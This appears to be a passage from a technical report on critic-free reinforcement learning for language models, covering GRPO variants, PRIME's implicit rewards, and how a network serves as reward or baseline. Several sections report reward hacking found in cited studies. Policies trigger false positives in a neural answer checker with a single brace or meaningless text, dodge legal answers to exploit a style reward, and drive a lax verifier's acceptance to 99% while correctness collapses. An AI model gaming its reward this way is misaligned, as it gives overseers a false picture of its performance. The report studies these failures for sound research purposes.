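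AGPO's extra term also creates a signal in groups where every response fails, by giving each response an advantage of −1. Groups where every response succeeds still have advantages of 0. The term acts like an extra reward of −1 for wrong answers, with no baseline subtracted, so on average it still moves the policy towards correct answers, but with more noise.

Plain REINFORCE++ also gives tied groups nonzero advantages. If half the responses in the batch are correct, each response to a problem the policy always solves gets an advantage of +1. These updates average to zero, so they add only noise. Hu and colleagues recommend subtracting the group mean for tasks such as repeated tool use, where many attempts are useless and can destabilise training.

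A reward model can output any number, so exact ties are rare. Suppose the policy has learned to answer 77 to the primes prompt every time. With a verifier, all the responses get the same reward, so GRPO stops learning from this prompt. With a reward model, the responses still get slightly different scores, which GRPO turns into full-sized advantages. The policy then keeps changing in response to small differences in style or errors in the reward model, even after it has learned the task.

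The same property can help when every answer is wrong. A learned score might show that one attempt went wrong only at the last step, while a verifier gives every failure the same reward. *VeriGate* (2026) uses the verifier's rewards when a group contains both correct and wrong responses, and a process reward model's scores for each step when every response is wrong. The reward model's scores therefore never override the verifier's rewards in a group with a correct answer, which limits the opportunity to exploit the reward model.

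### Exploiting a reward model without a critic

Ono and colleagues studied how far a critic-free method can exploit a reward model. They treated a stronger model's judgments as the truth so that they didn't need people to judge every response. This "gold" model picked the better response in each pair, and they trained a smaller reward model on its choices. They then used Dr. GRPO to train policies against the smaller model and had the gold model compare the policies' responses with reference responses.

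Dr. GRPO raised the win rate on all four summarisation tests but lowered it on both tests of general instructions (AlpacaFarm). The win rates, in percent, were:

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
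| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

In the runs with Pythia 1B, the reward model's scores kept rising while the gold model's scores peaked and then collapsed. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward model's accuracy in predicting which responses the gold model would score higher fell to near chance.

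Using larger groups did not solve the problem. Dr. GRPO's final win rate on this task was 26.2% with groups of 4 responses, 21.0% with groups of 8 and 23.2% with groups of 16. Larger groups give a more precise baseline for the expected reward, but the rewards still come from the same flawed model.

SignCert-PO, the method that Ono and colleagues propose, changes how much the update relies on each score. It estimates how far the last layer of the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage switched from positive to negative, or the reverse:

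$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

This distance is small if the advantage is small or if the response differs a lot from the rest of its group. SignCert-PO gives responses with a small distance less weight and can reverse their updates. When scores are close together, dividing by the group's standard deviation does almost the opposite, because it enlarges the advantages whose signs are least reliable.

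SignCert-PO still needed a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the gold model's scores collapsed under both methods. On summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SignCert-PO scored slightly lower than Dr. GRPO.

### Comparing reward models with rules

Replacing a reward model with a rule removes the reward model's errors, but the rule may have errors of its own. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained policies with GRPO against a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. In the main experiment, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared with all five random seeds. Each run sampled only 320 responses, in groups of eight per prompt.

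Tied rewards then make recovery difficult. If the verifier accepts each response independently with probability 99.4%, about 95% of groups of eight receive identical rewards. The policy gets almost no signal to change, even though nearly all its answers are wrong.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train models on legal questions, with a reward for features that make an answer look like a lawyer's work, such as citations and formal structure. As the policy drifted from its starting point, the correctness of its yes-or-no answers improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. Earlier work had found the same pattern with PPO and a learned reward model. The policy had partly switched to avoiding an answer, so it could exploit the reward even without a critic or a learned reward model in training.

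*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared reward sources more directly by testing rule-based and neural answer checkers in reinforcement learning on mathematics. GPT-4o independently graded 1,000 responses at each checkpoint. After about 450 iterations, the reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to check answers rose well above GPT-4o's assessment. The policy had learned to trigger false positives with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long meaningless text. The rule-based checker's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's assessment.

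Rules may reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, especially outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) therefore trained a compact language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent, and used its decisions as the reward for GRPO. This model agreed with Gemini 2.0 Flash much more often than rule-based checks did. High agreement on ordinary answers is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a checker will remain accurate when a policy is learning to produce wrong answers that the checker accepts.

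*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several automatic rewards on questions about images, some of which the model should refuse to answer. A larger Qwen model judged whether each response exploited the reward. For a 2-billion-parameter policy, the exploitation rate was 42.6% when the reward scored only the form of the output and favoured refusals. It fell to 25.5% when the reward also checked for keywords from the reference answer. Adding a crude keyword check of the visual evidence raised it to 27.7%.

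On another task, chart reading, Yao and colleagues found that a neural judge was more useful than such keyword checks. However, the same model supplied the reward and later evaluated the policy, so the policy may have learned to get high scores from that particular judge.

### Whether removing the critic changes exploitation

The choice of critic-free method can affect how quickly a policy exploits a reward. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave one exact refusal phrase a reward of +5 and every other response −1. Across models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the exploitation rates were 48–53% for GRPO and 67–68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with the smallest model to 45.5% with the largest.

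Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its normalisation. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO also divides by the group's standard deviation and did as badly as RLOO with the smallest model. None of the three methods has a critic, so the test can't show the effect of removing one.

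There is a good theoretical reason to expect that a critic wouldn't prevent exploitation: it learns from the same flawed rewards as the policy. Suppose λ is 1 and each reward is the true quality q plus an error e. A perfect critic predicts the average of q + e, so the advantage of a finished response is:

$$A = \big(q - \text{mean}(q)\big) + \big(e - \text{mean}(e)\big)$$

The mean of a very large group and a perfect critic have the same effect on the reward model's errors. Both baselines cancel the average error for the prompt but leave in place the extra reward that a response gets for fooling the reward model. A perfect critic would learn to predict the reward model's scores, including that extra reward.

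Shao and colleagues observe that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal, although roughly 20% of the labels are wrong even in PRM800K, a carefully prepared dataset of human judgments about solution steps. They suggest developing algorithms that work despite unreliable rewards, and reward models that can represent uncertainty.

Experiments with PPO confirm that keeping the critic does not by itself prevent a collapse in performance. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), every PPO run used a critic. PPO trained against an ordinary reward model scored 40.2 with a KL penalty but only 7.2 without it, and the policy without the penalty drifted much further. After the researchers adjusted the reward model to be more cautious about unfamiliar responses, PPO scored 40.8 without any penalty.

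None of these experiments measures what happens to exploitation when only the critic is removed. The chat experiment with REINFORCE++ had no PPO run. Ahmadian and colleagues trained PPO and RLOO against the same reward models, but they compared final response quality, not how far the rewards had diverged from it. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO to study their efficiency. A direct test would train copies of one policy against the same reward model, with and without a critic, and have independent judges score the responses at equal levels of drift. Both sets of runs would need the same form of KL penalty.

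## Networks that can serve as reward or as baseline

The same network can supply part of the reward in one run and a baseline in another. Its role depends on where its output enters the update, not on its name, its starting weights or how it learns. PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, is the clearest case because its developers tried one network in both roles.

### PRIME's implicit rewards

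PRIME adds a reward for every token to the verifier's reward for the whole response. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, get the token rewards from a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, by comparing its probabilities with those of a reference model:

$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here β only sets the scale of the rewards. A token's reward is 0.69β if $\pi_\phi$ gives it twice the reference model's probability, and −0.69β if $\pi_\phi$ gives it half.

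Nobody labels individual tokens or steps. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole response, $r_\phi(y)$, and the function σ turns this score into a probability that the response is correct. The loss compares that probability with the verifier's verdict o, which is 1 or 0:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\big[\,o \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) + (1-o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)\big]$$

The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which reports that training on labels for individual steps did not improve results further. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a weakness in the method, which uses the model to score unfinished responses even though the loss fits only the score of a finished one.

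In PRIME's main experiment, $\pi_\phi$ and the reference model both start as copies of the policy's starting model, so every token reward is 0 at first. With each new batch, $\pi_\phi$ then learns from the policy's latest responses and the verifier's correctness labels for them, much as a critic does. When Cui and colleagues froze an implicit model trained beforehand, it became steadily worse at telling the policy's correct responses from its wrong ones, while models that kept learning became better at it.

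### The same model as baseline and as reward

Cui and colleagues compared four ways of computing the advantage. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5-Math, which they had fine-tuned on worked solutions and then trained on mathematics and programming problems. They set λ and the discount factor to 1. In the table, $r_o(y)$ is the verifier's reward, V is an ordinary critic, and $v_\phi(y_{<t})$ is the sum of the implicit rewards before token t. The scores are average percentages after 240 steps, first on all seven benchmarks and then on the six other than AIME 2024:

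| Variant | Advantage of token t | All seven | Without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | $r_o(y)$ | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| Ordinary critic | $r_o(y) - V(y_{<t})$ | 35.8 | 40.2 |
| Implicit model as baseline | $r_o(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$ | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| Implicit model as reward | $r_o(y) + \sum_{s \ge t} r_\phi(y_s)$ | 37.8 | 42.9 |

Only the last variant clearly did better than using no baseline. Its lead was clearest in the verifier's rewards during training and smaller on the benchmarks. The 0.6-point gain from using the implicit model as a baseline comes entirely from solving three more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

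The formulas explain how the same numbers can have such different effects. The implicit rewards from token t onwards are the total for the response minus the part before t:

$$\sum_{s \ge t} r_\phi(y_s) = v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

The fourth advantage is therefore $r_o(y) + v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$, which is the third advantage plus $v_\phi(y)$. The shared term, $v_\phi(y_{<t})$, is fixed before the policy draws token t, so it is a valid baseline, and subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The extra term, $v_\phi(y)$, scores the finished response, so it depends on token t and every later token. Adding it changes the reward from $r_o(y)$ to $r_o(y) + v_\phi(y)$.

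Take the response to the primes prompt that counts 1 as a prime and ends in 78. The verifier gives it 0. Suppose the implicit rewards add up to −0.4 after the list, −0.6 after the additions and −0.7 at the end:

| Part of the response | Sum before this part | Advantage, model as baseline | Advantage, model as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of primes, including 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Additions | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
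| Final answer | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

The two columns differ by 0.7 in every row, so both variants distribute credit within the response the same way. PRIME's gain over the third variant must come from the score for the whole response, even though PRIME is promoted for rewarding individual tokens.

The table also shows why the implicit model makes a poor baseline for the verifier's reward. Its sum before the first token is always 0, however hard the prompt is, while a good critic would predict 0.5 for a problem that the policy solves half the time. The sum can later become negative, but the verifier's reward is never below 0. The sum is a much more natural baseline for $v_\phi(y)$, which is on the same scale. In its default form, PRIME therefore uses one network for both an extra reward and that reward's baseline.

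### Does PRIME change the goal?

Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based reward shaping, which gives extra reward for progress, as measured by a function called a potential, and is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) works out how much shaping adds to the total reward. With a discount factor of 1, the amount added is the final potential minus the initial potential.

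According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential must be zero at the end of a finite-length task for this to be harmless. The potential may change during training, so updating the implicit model is not a problem. But PRIME's potential at the end is $v_\phi(y)$, which differs between responses, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

A critic does meet the condition. Schulman and colleagues show that GAE can also be interpreted as reward shaping, with the critic's predictions as the potential. No reward remains after the last token, so the potential there is zero. At λ = 1, shaping adds only $-V(s_t)$ to a token's advantage, which is an ordinary baseline.

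PRIME may change the goal only slightly in practice. According to Cui and colleagues' analysis, an ideally trained implicit model would give each response the verifier's reward plus a constant that is fixed for each prompt. The combined reward would then be $2r_o(y) + c$, which ranks responses exactly as the verifier does. A real implicit model will score some correct responses higher than others, and training will favour the higher-scoring ones.

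Cui and colleagues also added the implicit rewards to methods with and without a critic, which lets us vary the two networks separately:

| Method | Critic | Verifier only | With implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | No | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | No | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| RLOO | No | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| PPO | Yes | 35.8 | 39.4 |

The implicit rewards helped all four methods. Cui and colleagues conclude that the critic isn't worth training, since RLOO did best without one. But a critic-free run with PRIME still has to train a second network. Each step took 680 seconds with PRIME, compared with 531 for RLOO alone, and nearly all of the extra time went to updating the implicit model. PRIME made up for the slower steps by needing only 40% as many to reach the same training reward.

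### Critics that start as reward models

Many PPO runs copy the reward model's weights into the critic. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that the critic's outputs are at first identical to the reward model's, which are negative at most tokens before the last. Training then gives the critic a new target. In one example from the paper, the reward model scores a finished summary at 4.5, and the critic learns to predict 4.5 from the first token on, apart from the KL penalties.

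The copied weights often matter only early in the run, as in the comparison of starting weights in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. But they can do lasting damage when responses are long, as the collapse in Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows. Even in that experiment, a verifier supplied all the rewards, and the reward model influenced the policy only through the critic's bootstrapped predictions.

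A single network can also serve as both reward and baseline. Nikulkov (2026) observes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the usual training on comparisons uses only the reward model's output at the last token. Its outputs at earlier tokens are close to meaningless. Halfway through a pair of responses, an ordinary 4-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one 50.4% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

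Nikulkov adds two terms to the loss. One pulls each output towards the next one, and the other pulls it towards the model's own final score:

$$\sum_{k<K} \big(r(x, y_{\le k}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Training treats the output at the last token, the final score $r(x,y)$, as a fixed target, and the earlier outputs act as the critic's predictions. The loss is therefore the critic's squared-error loss with the model's own score as the reward. Accuracy at the halfway point of a response rose to 78.1%, while accuracy on finished responses barely changed (90.3% before, 89.7% after). In PPO, one such network can replace both the reward model and the critic. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, and the trained policies were equally good.

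*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) goes further and trains a value model on the preference data instead of training a reward model on it. It argues that a critic which learns from a fixed reward model adds no information beyond what the preference data already contained. This is true of information about what people prefer, but the expected reward also depends on how the current policy is likely to continue, which a critic learns from the policy's responses during the run. A value model that replaces the reward model becomes the only network that represents which responses people prefer, so its errors become errors in the policy's training goal.

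DeepSeekMath had a milder version of this mixture. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which estimates the chance of still reaching the right answer. DeepSeekMath's reward model was trained on labels based on sampled continuations, which estimate that chance, so it had something close to a critic's task. It was still a reward model in the GRPO run because its scores determined which responses GRPO reinforced.

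### The step rewards hidden in GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with one reward per response is equivalent to a method with a reward for each step. These step rewards are averages of rewards that the run already has, so the title does not mean that GRPO contains a reward model.

Their proof needs two assumptions:

- The objective averages over all tokens in the group together, as DAPO does, instead of first averaging within each response.
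- The policy makes one update per batch, as in DeepSeekMath's first run, so clipping has no effect.

Suppose a verifier gives the four responses to the primes prompt rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Suppose also that the last three responses begin with the same sentence. Each token in that sentence has the same gradient in all three responses because the text before it is the same. GRPO adds the three contributions, giving that gradient a total weight of −1 − 1 + 1 = −1.

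We can get the same total by giving the shared sentence its own reward, the mean reward of the responses that begin with it, which is 1/3. Subtracting the group mean of 1/2 and dividing by the standard deviation of 1/2 gives an advantage of −1/3, so the three copies of the sentence again total −1. The theorem is just this result for any shared beginning, and the same argument proves it.

The 1/3 is also a rough estimate of what a critic would predict after that sentence, which is the average reward of responses that continue from it. GRPO computes this estimate from three samples, without training a network to predict it. This doesn't change the number of reward models in the run, which is zero if the rewards come from a verifier and one if they come from a reward model.

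Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics and found shared beginnings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six responses. A single shared token counts, so this figure doesn't show that the overlaps were long, but they grew considerably longer during training.

Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in how GRPO weights these steps. The fourth response is correct, yet the update makes its first sentence less likely because the other two responses that share it failed, and it counts this penalty three times. If most of the responses that share a beginning succeed, the update reinforces that beginning several times over, which discourages the policy from trying others. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of responses that share the text up to and including that token. In the example, the sentence's total weight becomes −1/3. (This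 λ has nothing to do with the GAE setting.)

I hesitate to call the original weighting a bug, because the policy gradient is an average over sampled responses, so a beginning that the policy produces three times as often should count three times as much. λ-GRPO removes this proportionality, and its average update can point in a different direction from GRPO's.

λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two small models, two KL penalty settings and five benchmarks. For the Qwen model without a KL penalty, λ-GRPO averaged 55.8% and GRPO 48.4%. Part of that gap comes from a poor GRPO run, which ended below the untrained model's 51.8%. With the penalty, λ-GRPO averaged 57.4% and GRPO 53.9%.

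### Judges called critics

Some papers use the word "critic" for a model that grades responses. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents that answer questions by using a search engine over several turns. Its "retrospective critic" is a frozen Qwen model that reads the agent's whole response along with the correct answer and labels each search as good or bad. In this report's terms, it is a judge model.

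A good search gets a reward of 1 and a bad one 0. CriticSearch divides each of these by their sum over the response and mixes the result with GRPO's usual advantage, which comes from the final answer:

$$\tilde{A}_{i,t} = \alpha\, \frac{r_{i,t}}{\sum_u r_{i,u} + \varepsilon} + (1-\alpha)\, A_i$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and α = 0.25 worked best. Suppose an agent makes three searches, two of them good, but its final answer is wrong and its GRPO advantage is −1. The good searches each get 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.625, and the bad one gets −0.75.

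The method adds the labels to the advantage and uses only GRPO's group mean as a baseline. The labels couldn't serve as a valid baseline because the judge's input includes the search it is labelling and everything that followed.

With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the judge raised the average share of exactly correct answers on four question-answering datasets from 35.3% to 38.4%, or to 36.6% when it had no access to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also compared several judges with human labels on 20 responses, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed about 80% of the time. The remaining disagreements matter more than a critic's errors would, because they go into the reward.

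Although the better-informed critic that Venkatraman and colleagues trained received the correct answer, it received none of the response's later text, so at λ = 1 its output served only as a baseline, not as a reward. The same was true in an experiment where the critic received the other responses in the group and their rewards instead of the correct answer.

### A test for any network

A network serves as a reward if changing its output, with everything else in the run held fixed, would change which responses training favours on average, and as a baseline if it would change only how noisy the updates are.

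The change has to treat responses to the same prompt differently, since adding 5 to every score for a prompt would have no effect on the average update even with a reward model. So suppose we raise the network's output wherever a response to the primes prompt has counted 1 as a prime:

| Network | Effect on the average update | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Favours the faulty list more | Reward |
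| Critic, λ = 1 | None | Baseline |
| Critic, λ below 1 | Favours the faulty list more, by an amount that depends on λ | Baseline and part of the training signal |
| PRIME's implicit model, subtracted only | None | Baseline |
| PRIME's implicit model, default use | Favours the faulty list more | Reward, with its own baseline |
| Nikulkov's model, output at the last token | Favours the faulty list more | Reward |
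| Nikulkov's model, earlier outputs, λ = 1 | None | Baseline |
| CriticSearch's judge, if it labels a bad search as good | Favours that search more | Reward |

The critic at λ = 1 has no effect because its higher prediction lowers the advantages of all continuations of the faulty list equally, successful or not, and the policy has already written the list by then. The table has no row for GRPO's hidden step rewards because no network outputs them, and they can change only if the rewards they average change.
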